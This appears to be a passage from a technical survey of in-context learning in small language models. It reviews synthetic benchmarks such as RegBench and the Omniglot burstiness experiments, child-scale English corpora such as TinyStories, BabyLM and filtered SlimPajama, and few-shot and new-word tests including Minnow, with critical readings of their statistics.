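A random guess from the automaton's alphabet would be correct about a quarter of the time, so the transformer had learned a lot about each new language from its context, apparently without reconstructing the automaton. One attention head found earlier occurrences of the last two symbols and attended to the symbols that followed, which makes it an induction head that matches two symbols instead of one. The transformer's predictions were also closer to those of a model that counts three-symbol sequences (a distance of 0.21) than to the true probabilities (0.36, measured over the first 100 symbols).

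The n-gram heads in the table perform this matching by a fixed rule. Akyürek and colleagues also added them to language models with 340 million parameters, trained on 7 billion tokens of ordinary text. The transformer's perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, fell from 16.96 to 15.82. RegBench is realistic in a useful way, since it helped identify a change that improves language modelling, but the lower perplexity doesn't show that the models respond to few-shot prompts in the same way.

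RegBench removes one of GINC's mismatches with language, because the transformer succeeded on it while LSTMs, which did best on GINC, struggled. But using a new generator for every sequence is not enough to produce that ranking, since Mamba beat the transformer on Elmoznino and colleagues' HMMs. RegBench probably favours transformers because its symbols come from sharply defined rules, which make it useful to look up earlier matches. The amount of training may also matter, as most of the other networks on RegBench needed very large training sets to match simple counting methods.

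Later papers have used RegBench to compare training methods. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) tested models that gain layers during training and models that apply the same few layers repeatedly. Both kinds predicted new languages better than an ordinary transformer of equal depth, and their advantage was largest around the fourth string. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) added noise to the benchmark's prompts by replacing 4 of 32 labels with random tokens or drawing 4 of 32 samples from a different automaton. These tests are milder than the usual random-label experiments.

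All the RegBench models were trained on episodes, meaning that each training sequence required them to learn a new case. That is why they can handle new cases, as in the linear-regression task. RegBench imitates language better than linear regression does because its outputs are structured strings and its predictions are probabilities, but it offers no better evidence about how in-context learning emerges from ordinary documents.

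### Burstiness and common words

Natural text has statistical properties that these grammars mostly lack. Words are bursty, meaning that a rare word is much more likely to appear again once it has appeared. Word frequencies also roughly follow Zipf's law, with the probability of the word at rank r proportional to 1/r^α and α near 1. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) tested whether such properties encourage in-context learning.

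The experiments use Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, instead of text. Each training sequence contains eight images, each followed by its label, and then a ninth image that a 12-layer transformer has to label. In a bursty sequence, the ninth image's character has already appeared three times. A second character also appears three times, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label.

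Each character keeps the same label throughout training. A model can therefore memorise the label, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning, or copy it from the sequence. They tested the two abilities separately:

- For in-context learning, they showed four examples each of two new characters, labelled 0 and 1 at random, and asked for the label of another image of one of them. Chance is 50%.
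- For in-weights learning, they asked for the usual label of a familiar character that did not appear earlier in the sequence. Chance is about 1 in 1,600.

In-context learning required bursty sequences and many characters. It became stronger as the share of bursty sequences rose, and as the number of classes grew from 100 to 1,600 and then, with rotated and mirrored images, to 12,800. Giving each character several possible labels, but keeping its label fixed within a sequence, also helped, as did using varied handwriting instead of identical images. The changes that make memorising harder or less reliable push the model towards using the context.

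With all classes equally common (α = 0), models that were good at in-context learning were poor at memorising classes, and vice versa. The two abilities coexisted when 90% of sequences were bursty, there were 12,800 classes, and class frequencies followed Zipf's law with α = 1. At α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of draws, compared with less than 0.1% at α = 0. The model can memorise these common classes but still needs the context for the many rare ones. At α = 0 it memorised almost nothing, and at values above 1 it lost in-context learning. Chan and colleagues note that the best value could change with the training setup, so its match with natural language may be a coincidence.

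The coexistence result resembles the finding that Qwen3 models are influenced by both the examples and the meaning of label words, but it doesn't show what happens when the two influences conflict. Chan and colleagues tested familiar characters with new labels, and accuracy was only slightly higher than for unfamiliar characters. But they compared only the model's scores for 0 and 1, so a memorised label outside that pair could not count as the model's answer. Including the memorised label in the comparison would make this close to a flipped-label test.

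The models handle characters that were absent from training, a clear improvement on GINC. Their training falls between training on ordinary documents and episodic training. Labels stay the same across sequences, unlike in episodic training, but every sequence is a list of labelled examples, and the loss counts only the final answer. Because 90% of sequences are bursty, copying from the context is nearly always enough to answer correctly. The study is therefore good evidence about which statistics favour in-context learning, but weaker evidence that they would produce it in running text.

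The outcome also depends on architecture and training length, as well as data statistics. LSTMs and simpler recurrent networks never rose above chance on the in-context test. Some transformers that had started to rely on the context moved back towards memorised labels as training continued. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* reports that, in an Omniglot experiment where every sequence was bursty, growing or looping the layers helped models retain in-context learning but weakened in-weights learning.

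### Instructions before the examples

In the lists of candidate rules that Lin and colleagues place before their examples, each rule assigns 0 or 1 to every input in a small set, and one rule on the list generates the examples. With four inputs, a, b, c and d, there are 16 possible rules. Suppose the list contains these three:

| Rule | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
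| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the first example shows that a has the label 1, only rule 3 on the list fits, and the model can work out the other three labels. Without the list, eight of the 16 rules still fit, and they are evenly split on each remaining label, so it is unsurprising that the list raises accuracy. Testing whether a model can use a list it has never seen is more informative.

Lin and colleagues tested transformers first on lists that combined familiar rules in new ways, then on lists of rules that had appeared on no training list. They also varied the length of the lists. The transformers generalised to new lists and new rules, and a few dozen training lists were enough for near-perfect results. In some tests, the model had to identify the rule itself from the smallest set of examples that determined it, which is a stricter test than predicting one label.

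The model does well on unseen tasks, but only after episodic training with instructions that spell out the possible answers. A real instruction works only because the model already knows what the words mean, whereas a model can use these lists of rules without knowing that. Models trained on the lists therefore can't show how a language model connects an instruction with abilities from pretraining.

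Lin and colleagues describe an earlier design by Xuanyuan and co-authors (2024) that allows finer control over what the instruction reveals. Its tasks are sums in modular arithmetic with two hidden coefficients, and the instruction gives the operation and a range for each coefficient. Narrowing the ranges makes the instruction more informative without changing the examples, so an experimenter can measure how many examples a more precise instruction replaces.

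## How are child-scale English corpora built, and what do they keep of ordinary text?

Child-scale corpora consist of real English, unlike GINC and most of its successors. Researchers have built them by having large language models write simple stories, by filtering ordinary text to a limited vocabulary, and by collecting language that children hear or read. Some limit the vocabulary and others limit the amount of text, and not all preserve whole documents.

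### Stories written to order

For *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in words that a typical 3- or 4-year-old would understand. The main difficulty was variety, because a language model given the same prompt repeatedly writes very similar stories. Eldan and Li therefore compiled a list of about 1,500 basic words, and each prompt asked for a story using a verb, a noun and an adjective drawn from it at random. One prompt asked for a story with the words "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", a dialogue and a bad ending.

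If the list were split evenly between the three word classes, it would allow 125 million combinations, far more than the roughly 2 million stories in the corpus. Stories can also use words outside the list, since the prompt otherwise asks only for very simple words. *Regional Tiny Stories* (Patil, Inamdar and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for Hindi, Marathi and Bengali.

A variant called TinyStories-Instruct precedes each story with a random subset of four types of instruction: words to include, a sentence to include, features such as a plot twist, and a short summary.

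The stories are still formulaic. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found "once upon a time" in 59% of them. Their alternative, SimpleStories, contains 2 million English stories generated by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specifies a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, as well as the part of speech and first letter of the opening word. The most common four-word phrase in SimpleStories, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of the stories.

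The prompts also provide labels, which restore some of the control that English corpora lack. A story's topic is a document-level variable that the experimenter knows, much like a concept in GINC. But the label is less closely tied to the text than in GINC, because the model writing the story may not follow the prompt closely. When Finke and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to recover the labels from 200 stories, it identified the topic correctly 49% of the time and the style 14.5% of the time.

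A GPT-based judge scored models trained on SimpleStories higher than a larger TinyStories model. Much of the advantage may come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Replacing a general-purpose tokenizer with a custom set of 4,096 tokens raised coherence by 26.7 points out of 100 on the same corpus. It is also uncertain whether simple wording makes such corpora easy for small models to learn. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025) challenge that explanation in *Readability ≠ Learnability*. The repeated phrases in TinyStories suggest an alternative, since predictable text is easy to learn whatever its vocabulary.

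A related method has a language model rewrite human text in simpler language. *TinyHelen's First Curriculum* (2025) used a prompt that instructs the model to keep only the main storyline of a web page and avoid stock openings. In *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, Velasco and Roque trained models on original and simplified versions of the same texts. Matched versions are useful for a testbed because they differ much more in complexity than in content.

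### Ordinary text through a child's vocabulary

CHILDES is an archive of transcribed talk between children and their caregivers. AO-CHILDES, a selection from it, contains about 5 million words of American English addressed to children up to the age of 6, according to *A systematic framework for generating novel experimental hypotheses from language models* (2024). In *Honey, I Shrunk the Language*, Deshpande, Pechi and colleagues (2023) used a list of about 21,000 distinct words from AO-CHILDES to filter web pages, books and Wikipedia. They kept a sentence or passage only if every word was on the list, ignoring numbers. They then joined about 44 million separately filtered sentences into 6 million sequences, so sentences that are adjacent in a sequence may have been far apart in the original text.

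Muckatira, Deshpande and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Abilities in Reduced-Scale Generative Language Models*, applied a less strict filter to SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of pretraining text. Their list has 21,036 words. The filter builds chunks of listed words, whole numbers and symbols from each document, allowing up to 1.5% of a chunk's tokens to be other words. When a chunk exceeds that limit, the filter ends it and starts a new one at the next sentence. To be included, a chunk needs at least 32 tokens in the 22-billion-token corpus and at least 100 in the 2.1-billion-token corpus.

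Consider an invented paragraph in which "photosynthesis" is the only word not on the list:

> Our class grew beans in jars by the window. Each jar had wet paper, one bean and a name on it. After four days most of the beans had a small white root. Mine had none. The teacher said that photosynthesis had not started yet. So I moved my jar into the sun. Two days later it had a root, a stem and two green leaves, and it was the tallest in the room.

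If punctuation marks count as tokens, the first four sentences have 41 tokens and "photosynthesis" is the 46th. One unlisted word in 46 is 2.2%, so the chunk ends and the next one begins at "So I moved my jar". Suppose the filter drops the sentence with the unlisted word and any chunk below the minimum length. With a minimum of 32 tokens, chunks of 41 and 33 tokens remain, but the reason for moving the jar is gone. With a minimum of 100, nothing remains.

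The result also depends on how much permitted text comes before the unlisted word. If 30 more permitted tokens preceded "photosynthesis", it would be the 76th token, or 1.3% of the chunk, and the filter would keep the whole paragraph. In general, a chunk can't include its first unlisted word before the 67th token.

The filter changes the mix of genres as well as the vocabulary. These are the shares of tokens in the 2.1-billion-token corpus and in an unfiltered sample of about the same size:

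| Source | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Books | 4.0% | 51.2% |
| Common Crawl (web pages) | 52.7% | 18.4% |
| C4 (cleaned web pages) | 26.3% | 24.9% |
| GitHub (code) | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| arXiv (scientific papers) | 4.6% | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| StackExchange (questions and answers) | 3.2% | 3.1% |

A model trained on the filtered text therefore differs from one trained on the original in both the words and the kinds of document it has seen. Isolating the effect of vocabulary would require an unfiltered control with the same shares of books and web pages as the filtered text.

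### Language that children meet

The English part of CHILDES has about 29 million words, including speaker labels and other markup, in 11,000 conversations, according to *Is Child-Directed Speech Effective Training Data for Language Models?* (Feng, Goodman and Frank, 2024). Utterances average only 3.85 words, but a conversation has about 448 of them. A conversation is therefore roughly 1,700 words long, about ten times the length of a TinyStories story.

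The BabyLM corpora come from a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child encounters. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. They rounded the upper figure up to 100 million words for the larger corpus. The smaller corpus has 10 million words, which corresponds to a child's exposure in the first two to five years.

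About 56% of BabyLM's text is transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles are the largest source at 31%, followed by Simple English Wikipedia at 15%, while CHILDES provides only 5%. Much of the text is not childlike, since it also includes ordinary Wikipedia and books for adults. BabyLM is child-scale in quantity, unlike the filtered SlimPajama corpora, which only limit vocabulary to a child's level.

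| Corpus | Size | Vocabulary | Length of a document | Genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 2 million stories, about 350 million words | Simple words, seeded from a list of about 1,500 | 175 words on average | Children's stories |
| SimpleStories (English) | 2 million stories, about 450 million words | Simple words, with restrictions on names | 225 words on average | Stories in varied styles |
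| Filtered SlimPajama | 22 billion or 2.1 billion tokens | 21,036 words, plus up to 1.5% others | Chunks of at least 32 or 100 tokens | About half books, the rest mostly web pages |
| CHILDES (English) | 29 million words | 74,500 distinct words | About 1,700 words | Talk with children |
| BabyLM | 10 million or 100 million words | 443,000 distinct words in a 29-million-word sample | Varies, often with no marked end | Speech, subtitles, books, encyclopedias |

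Muckatira and colleagues also plotted word frequency against rank in their smaller corpus, with both on logarithmic scales, and fitted a line with a slope of −1.11. On that line, the word at rank 1,000 is about 1/2,100 as common as the top word, compared with 1/1,000 for a slope of −1. They interpret the slope as a sign that the text is naturalistic. This is weak evidence, because shuffling every word in the corpus would destroy all grammar and meaning without changing the slope. They also acknowledge that filtering makes word frequencies and sequence lengths differ from those of regular English.

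### How much coherence survives

In the theory of Xie and colleagues, models learn to infer a hidden concept because it stays the same throughout a document. Coherence over long passages is therefore one of the first things to check in a corpus. Stories written for a corpus are coherent because each follows one plot with the same characters, but they run to only about 200 words. CHILDES conversations are longer. Warstadt and colleagues sampled BabyLM's sources in chunks of at least 2,000 lines, which should preserve most of the coherence within documents, but line breaks don't consistently mark where documents end. A researcher therefore can't easily tell whether a model is using information from the current document or the previous one.

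The vocabulary filter probably reduces coherence, as the bean example suggests, but this is inferred from the procedure, not measured. The training figures give some further support. For the 22-billion-token corpus, Muckatira and colleagues made 41,697 updates, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or about 21.9 billion tokens. That is almost the whole corpus, which leaves little room for padding, so chunks shorter than 1,024 tokens must usually have shared a sequence with other chunks, possibly from unrelated documents. Models for the smaller corpus trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so they couldn't learn longer dependencies even where the text had them.

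Feng and colleagues trained GPT-2 on CHILDES with the utterances in each conversation either in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling lowered accuracy on a grammar test from 78.3% to 77.3%, a small change given the variation between runs, and also worsened the model's judgements of word similarity. It had little or no effect with TinyDialogues, which consists of conversations written by GPT-4. Local coherence can therefore matter even for knowledge of single words, though neither test involved learning from examples in a prompt.

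### Repeated formats and bursts of rare words

Repeating a format within a document, as in a list of translations, can encourage in-context learning, but most of the repetition in TinyStories is between documents. A model can memorise "once upon a time" in its weights, and Finke and colleagues found strong traces of it in the weights of a one-layer model trained on the corpus. TinyStories-Instruct has the same limitation because each entry contains one set of instructions and one story, while a few-shot prompt contains several such pairs in a row.

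The vocabulary filter probably removes many of the lists that resemble few-shot prompts. A list of English words with their French translations would exceed the 1.5% limit, and so would most lists of people and their nationalities. Number patterns could pass the filter because it allows whole numbers and symbols, and so could questions and answers in plain language. BabyLM does not use this filter and includes Wikipedia, so it may keep more of these lists, although it has far less text.

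The word list also limits bursts of rare words, which Chan and colleagues found to encourage in-context learning in their image experiments. The rare words most likely to recur within a document are names and technical terms, many of which are not on the list. A document that used one of these unlisted words three times in 100 tokens would be at twice the permitted rate. Rarer words on the list can still appear in bursts.

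TinyStories, by contrast, may create bursts because its prompts request particular words. In the story written for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", "thunder" appears three times and "ancient" twice. If the list had about 500 nouns, each would be requested in only about 4,000 of the 2 million stories but could recur within any of those 4,000. Speech to children can be even burstier. In a short CHILDES exchange that Feng and colleagues reproduce, "star" or "stars" makes up 7 of 22 words. These examples are only suggestive, and a proper comparison would measure how much more likely a word is to appear again in the same document than in another.

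Bursts of this kind also differ from those in Chan and colleagues' most favourable conditions, where a written character could have different labels in different sequences. "Thunder" means the same thing in every story, so the model needs the context mainly to predict that the word will appear again. Story characters' names and possessions change from story to story, and probably provide the best training in using earlier text that such a corpus offers.

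### Fluent stories and instruction following

Eldan and Li used GPT-4 to grade the stories their models wrote. They composed about 50 story openings, many ending mid-sentence, and generated ten continuations of each. GPT-4 marked these out of 10 for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. For TinyStories-Instruct, they used 50 new sets of instructions, and GPT-4 marked how well each story followed its set. In the table below, width is the number of values the model uses to represent each token.

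| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 6.14 | 4.45 | 4.34 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| Width 768, 2 layers | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.62 | 9.34 | 8.36 |
| GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) | 6.43 | 6.04 | – |
| GPT-4 | 8.75 | 9.93 | 9.31 |

The small models write children's stories much better than GPT-2 large does, but they trained on nothing else. GPT-4 also helped write the training stories, so it may favour their style. Even so, the consistency scores are good evidence that the models use information from the prompt, because continuing a story sensibly requires keeping track of who the characters are and what has happened to them.

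Continuing a story doesn't require the model to learn a task from examples. The opening contains no worked input-output pairs, and the model was already trained to continue stories. Following instructions is closer to in-context learning, because the prompt determines what the model should write. But the model learned what "Words:" and "Summary:" mean directly from its training entries, so it has no new mapping to work out.

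Eldan and Li also removed every training entry that combined a summary with a list of required words. They show a 33-million-parameter model still following both instructions together. The model thus generalised to a new combination of familiar instructions, somewhat like the new combinations of known functions in Hahn and Goyal's experiments. Here, though, the prompt stated the task, so the model didn't have to infer it from examples.

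## Do models trained on child-scale English learn from examples in the prompt?

In the few tests so far, models trained on child-scale English by ordinary next-token prediction have gained little or nothing from worked examples in the prompt. This is limited evidence against the corpora, because small models trained on ordinary text also gain little. Models with about 100 million parameters can learn new words from context after training on a few million words of child-scale English, but the ones known to do this were trained on episodes.

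### Zero-shot results on simplified tasks

Muckatira and colleagues trained two models, Simple 165M and Simple 100M, on their 22-billion-token corpus of vocabulary-filtered text. They also used the word list to filter the questions in eight standard benchmarks. On these, Simple 165M averaged 0.64 with no examples in the prompt. Pythia 1B, which is six times larger and trained on ordinary text, averaged 0.62.

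A zero-shot prompt has no examples to learn from, so zero-shot scores mainly show what the models learned in pretraining. Muckatira and colleagues still count these results as in-context learning because the models solve the tasks without fine-tuning.

| Filtered task | Simple 165M | Pythia 1B | Guess or constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA (likelier cause or effect) | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
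| BLiMP (which sentence is grammatical?) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.67 | 0.67 | about 0.67 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| SST-2 (positive or negative review) | 0.64 | 0.65 | about 0.64 |
| ARC-Easy (science questions) | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| MNLI (like RTE, with three answers) | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Muckatira and colleagues give 0.50 as the chance level for MRPC and SST-2, but the scores suggest a higher baseline for both. On MRPC, five of the eight models tested scored exactly 0.67, as they would if each always gave the same answer. On SST-2, Simple 165M scored 0.64 and Pythia 160M scored 0.36. These scores add up to 1, as they would if one model always answered "positive" and the other always answered "negative". *GPT or BERT* (Charpentier and Samuel, 2024) reports a majority baseline of 51.8% for SST-2, so the vocabulary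 filter probably changed the balance of reviews. Simple 165M therefore shows no clear ability on three of the eight tasks.

Simple 165M's lead over Pythia 1B also depends on very few questions. Without RTE, Pythia 1B leads by 0.63 to 0.62. Muckatira and colleagues don't state the sizes of the filtered test sets, but all eight RTE scores are multiples of 1/14 after rounding, which suggests that the RTE set has only 14 questions. If so, Simple 165M got 11 right and Pythia 1B got 7. A model that guessed at random would get at least 11 right about 3% of the time, and at least one of eight such models would do so about 20% of the time. The ARC-Easy scores fit a much larger set of about 340 questions.

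Comparing models of equal size gives better evidence about the corpus. Muckatira and colleagues trained 18 pairs of models with 1 to 165 million parameters. One model in each pair trained on 2.1 billion tokens of filtered text and the other on a similar amount of unfiltered text. In zero-shot tests at the largest size, the filtered-text model did better on filtered PIQA (0.653 against 0.565) and filtered BLiMP (0.794 against 0.768). It also did better on unfiltered PIQA, but worse on unfiltered ARC-Easy (0.330 against 0.370). The gains could come from the filtered corpus's simpler vocabulary or its much larger share of books.

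### What happened when the prompt included examples

Muckatira and colleagues also tested the larger Simple models and three Pythia models on prompts with one to four examples from the filtered tasks. They averaged each result over three runs with different examples. The scores below leave out BLiMP, so the zero-shot figures differ slightly from the earlier averages.

| Examples in the prompt | Simple 165M | Simple 100M | Pythia 1B | Pythia 410M | Pythia 160M |
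|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Simple 165M performed worse with examples in the prompt, and most of the drop came with the first example. Unlike GPT-3 on LAMBADA, it had not recovered by the fourth.

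The corpus does not convincingly explain the lack of improvement. Pythia 1B, trained on ordinary text, gained only 0.01 from four examples, and the scores of the two smaller Pythia models did not change. Simple 100M was trained on the same filtered corpus as Simple 165M, but its score hardly changed.

The fall in Simple 165M's score may also partly reflect the small size of the RTE set. If that set has 14 questions, each answer changes the seven-task average by about 0.01 in a single run. A fall on RTE from 11 correct answers to 7 would lower the average by 0.04, half of the total loss. Muckatira and colleagues report only averages for the few-shot tests, so readers can't check this. Pythia 160M's flat scores are not very informative, because guesses and constant answers would average about 0.48 on these tasks.

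The corpus may still be a cause, since its training sequences probably often joined chunks from unrelated documents. A model trained this way could learn that text before a break rarely helps predict what follows, while a few-shot prompt requires it to use patterns from before a break. Testing whether the corpus matters would require training a 165-million-parameter model on the same number of tokens of unfiltered text, ideally from the same mix of sources, and evaluating it with the same examples. The 18 pairs of models come closest to this comparison, but Muckatira and colleagues report only zero-shot results for them. Those models were also trained on 128-token sequences, which are too short for many few-shot prompts.

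Lu and colleagues tested larger models, of around 2 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text, and even these gained only about 2% on average from five examples. Almost all of them improved substantially on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, but not on PIQA, one of Muckatira and colleagues' seven tasks. On RTE, an average gain of about 2 points would amount to two questions, so Muckatira and colleagues' test could easily miss it. They attribute their flat results to model size and note that Brown and colleagues' results for similarly small models agree with theirs. This seems the best explanation of the few-shot scores, though it leaves open whether a larger model trained on the filtered corpus would learn from examples.

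### Few-shot prompts for TinyStories models

*Is attention required for ICL?* (Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick) includes a few-shot test designed for models trained on TinyStories. The researchers trained 13 types of network, each with about 33 million parameters, on 5.12 billion tokens of the stories. They wrote 200 pairs of sentences in which the first describes an event in Lily's life and the second calls her happy or sad. In one pair, Lily scrapes her knee and is sad. Each prompt contains several complete pairs, with the two labels balanced, followed by an event for which the model has to supply the feeling. The researchers built 2,000 prompts for each number of examples.

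Accuracy rose with the first few examples and then quickly levelled off for nearly every type of network. The researchers doubt that this was real learning. They suggest that the examples moved probability from other words to both "happy" and "sad", without helping the model choose between them. A model that would otherwise continue "Lily is" with "playing" can get more answers right just by switching to one of the two allowed words. Liu found a similar preference for the labels shown in the prompt in much larger models.

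When the researchers swapped "happy" and "sad" throughout the prompt, most networks failed to follow the new rule. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that small models keep answering according to what the label words mean. But accuracy alone can't show whether the examples had no influence (R is zero, in Gao and Gao's terms) or too little to overcome word meaning (R is positive but smaller than P). Gao and Gao's calculation from log-probabilities would separate these cases.

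The exception was Hyena, a network that uses long convolutions instead of attention. With flipped labels, its accuracy rose steadily up to about five examples per label. With normal labels, it peaked early and then declined, and the researchers could not reconcile the two results. Longer prompts may have weakened the influence of word meaning on Hyena's answers without strengthening the influence of the examples. P would then fall while R stayed the same, and accuracy would move towards 50% in both versions. Only accuracy clearly above 50% with flipped labels would show that Hyena had learned the flipped rule.

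The paper also measures how much lower the prediction error is at the 500th token of a sequence than at the 50th. Most of the networks improved abruptly on this measure during training, as Olsson and colleagues had found for transformers, and the transformers and Mamba scored highest. But TinyStories stories are short, so the two tokens usually belong to different stories, and the error may be lower at the 500th simply because the model has seen more of the current story. The researchers also distinguish this measure from few-shot prompting, and Hyena, which was among the better networks on this measure, still showed the strange decline with normal labels.

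Charpentier and Samuel used a few-shot test to compare next-token prediction with training on masked words, where the model fills in gaps using the text on both sides. The models were trained under BabyLM's limit of 100 million words. The researchers gave each model 20 randomly chosen examples before it classified SST-2 reviews, and repeated the test 20 times with different examples. This design can rank training methods, but because the number of examples was always 20, it can't separate what the examples contributed from what the model had already learned about positive and negative words.

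### Training a model to learn new words

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning*, took a more direct approach with Minnow, a method that trains a model on episodes in which the same unknown word appears in several sentences. For the word "ski", the sentences might be "Susie learned to ___ last winter", "People ___ on tall mountains" and "I saw Susie ___ fast". The model predicts every token in the sequence, so it can use earlier sentences to help predict later ones.

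The blank is the same placeholder token for every hidden word. Its meaning changes between episodes, so the model can't store it in its weights. Wang and colleagues also assigned each sentence to at most one hidden word, and replaced that word with an "unknown" marker wherever else it appeared. Between batches of episodes, the model trained on groups of unrelated sentences without the placeholder, which helped it learn the rest of the language.

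One training set came from speech to children in CHILDES and had 5.8 million tokens, with 7,790 words to learn in context. The other came from BabyLM and had 7.8 million tokens, with 15,821 such words. Episodes made up about a third of the CHILDES tokens and just over a quarter of the BabyLM tokens. The models were modified versions of Pythia 160M with 87 million and 103 million parameters, and they trained for 30 passes over the data.

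The main test uses words that never appeared in training. The model receives a new sentence with a blank and must choose which of four hidden words belongs there. Each hidden word comes with four example sentences that use it. The model calculates the probability of the new sentence after each set of examples, and the word whose examples give the highest probability counts as its answer. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

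Models trained from scratch scored 72% on CHILDES and 77% on BabyLM. Llama-3 8B, which trained on far more text, scored 71% and 78% on the same questions with the nonsense word "dax" in the blank. The table also shows results for eight candidate words, longer episodes of ten sentences, and Llama-3 8B after training with Minnow.

| Test | Minnow from scratch | Llama-3 8B with "dax" | Llama-3 8B with the word deleted | Llama-3 8B trained with Minnow |
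|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHILDES, 4 words | 72.3% | 71.1% | 58.3% | 79.1% |
| CHILDES, 8 words | 59.8% | 60.0% | 46.5% | 70.4% |
| CHILDES, 4 words, ten sentences | 75.1% | 76.5% | 66.6% | 84.9% |
| BabyLM, 4 words | 77.4% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 86.5% |
| BabyLM, 8 words | 67.5% | 69.7% | 60.1% | 80.5% |

The similar scores don't mean that the small models learn words as well as Llama. When Wang and colleagues trained Llama with Minnow, they adjusted only the vectors for the placeholder and the separator between sentences. This raised its accuracy by 8 points on both four-word tests, so Llama probably had most of the ability already and "dax" was a poor placeholder for testing it. Replacing "skiing" with "dax", for example, produces "Susie goes dax", which is misleading because "dax" lacks the usual ending. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the baseline. But Llama may also have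 recognised some of the words or sentences from its pretraining, while the small models had never seen the test words.

### How much does the new word contribute?

When Wang and colleagues deleted the new word from every sentence, Llama still scored 58% on CHILDES and 70% on BabyLM. A group of sentences about cooking makes another sentence about cooking more likely, whether or not the model learns anything about the missing word. On CHILDES, about 72% of Llama's advantage over guessing remained after the deletion:

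(58.3 − 25) / (71.1 − 25) = 33.3 / 46.1 ≈ 0.72

On BabyLM, about 85% remained, which is why Wang and colleagues call the task a relatively weak test of learning word meanings. They did not report the same check for the models trained from scratch, so part of those models' scores of 72% and 77% could come from matching topics.

A second test removes this shortcut. The model sees one sentence for each of two new words from different grammatical categories, then must choose which word fits a sentence on an unrelated subject. If one of the new words fills the blank in "She ___ at the group", for instance, the model should treat it as a verb and prefer it in "The colonel ___ us to a hotel". Guessing would be right half the time.

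| Categories to distinguish | From scratch, CHILDES | From scratch, BabyLM | Llama-3 8B | Llama-3 8B trained with Minnow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun and verb | 84.5% | 93.5% | 71.0% | 86.3% |
| Noun and adjective | 73.5% | 86.2% | 66.0% | 84.0% |
| Noun and adverb | 62.2% | 67.8% | 64.0% | 81.3% |
| Verb and adjective | 92.3% | 95.7% | 70.5% | 92.7% |
| Verb and adverb | 38.5% | 56.7% | 53.0% | 78.8% |
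| Adjective and adverb | 53.8% | 62.3% | 61.5% | 72.8% |
| Average | 67.5% | 77.0% | 64.3% | 82.7% |

This is better evidence that the small models learn something about a new word from its context. They distinguish verbs from adjectives well after one example of each, though the model trained on CHILDES does worse than chance on verbs and adverbs. The comparison with Llama is still uneven because the small models have a fixed vocabulary, so many words in the test sentences are replaced with an "unknown" marker. Wang and colleagues say this could make the task easier.

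### Learned from episodes or from ordinary text?

Minnow shows that a small model can learn to use new words in context when trained on a few million tokens of English. The episodes train this ability directly, so the result doesn't show whether it would emerge from ordinary training on such text. Testing that would require training a model of the same size on the same sentences without episodes, and Wang and colleagues report no such control. The ability can arise from ordinary pretraining, as it does in Llama, but at a much larger scale.

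One useful control would use the same placeholder for a different word in each sentence of a sequence. The model would see the same sentences and number of blanks, but earlier blanks would no longer help with later ones, so any remaining accuracy on the first test would come from topic matching and general knowledge of English. A second control could be to train a model on whole documents with the rare words left in place, then introduce the placeholder only at test time with a minimal adjustment like the one Wang and colleagues made to Llama.

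The design of *Repetition Without Exclusivity* (2026) would suit such a comparison. The paper studies how small language models link words to what they refer to, using GPT-2 models trained from scratch on AO-CHILDES, with 20 nonsense tokens added to the vocabulary. It covers three model sizes, from 2.9 to 33.5 million parameters, and three training lengths, with five random starting points for each combination, for a total of 45 models. Running Minnow's tests on a similar grid of models, trained with and without episodes, would separate the effects of size, training length and training format, and show how much results vary by chance.

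Minnow helps narrow down why Muckatira and colleagues found no few-shot gains. They suggest that 100 to 165 million parameters may be too few for few-shot learning on simplified language. But Minnow's models learned from context with no more parameters and less than a thousandth as much training text. In *Is attention required for ICL?*, networks with at most about half a million parameters learned linear regression and associative recall from episodes. Small size therefore doesn't rule out in-context learning, but it may still prevent the ability from emerging when it only occasionally helps predict the training text.

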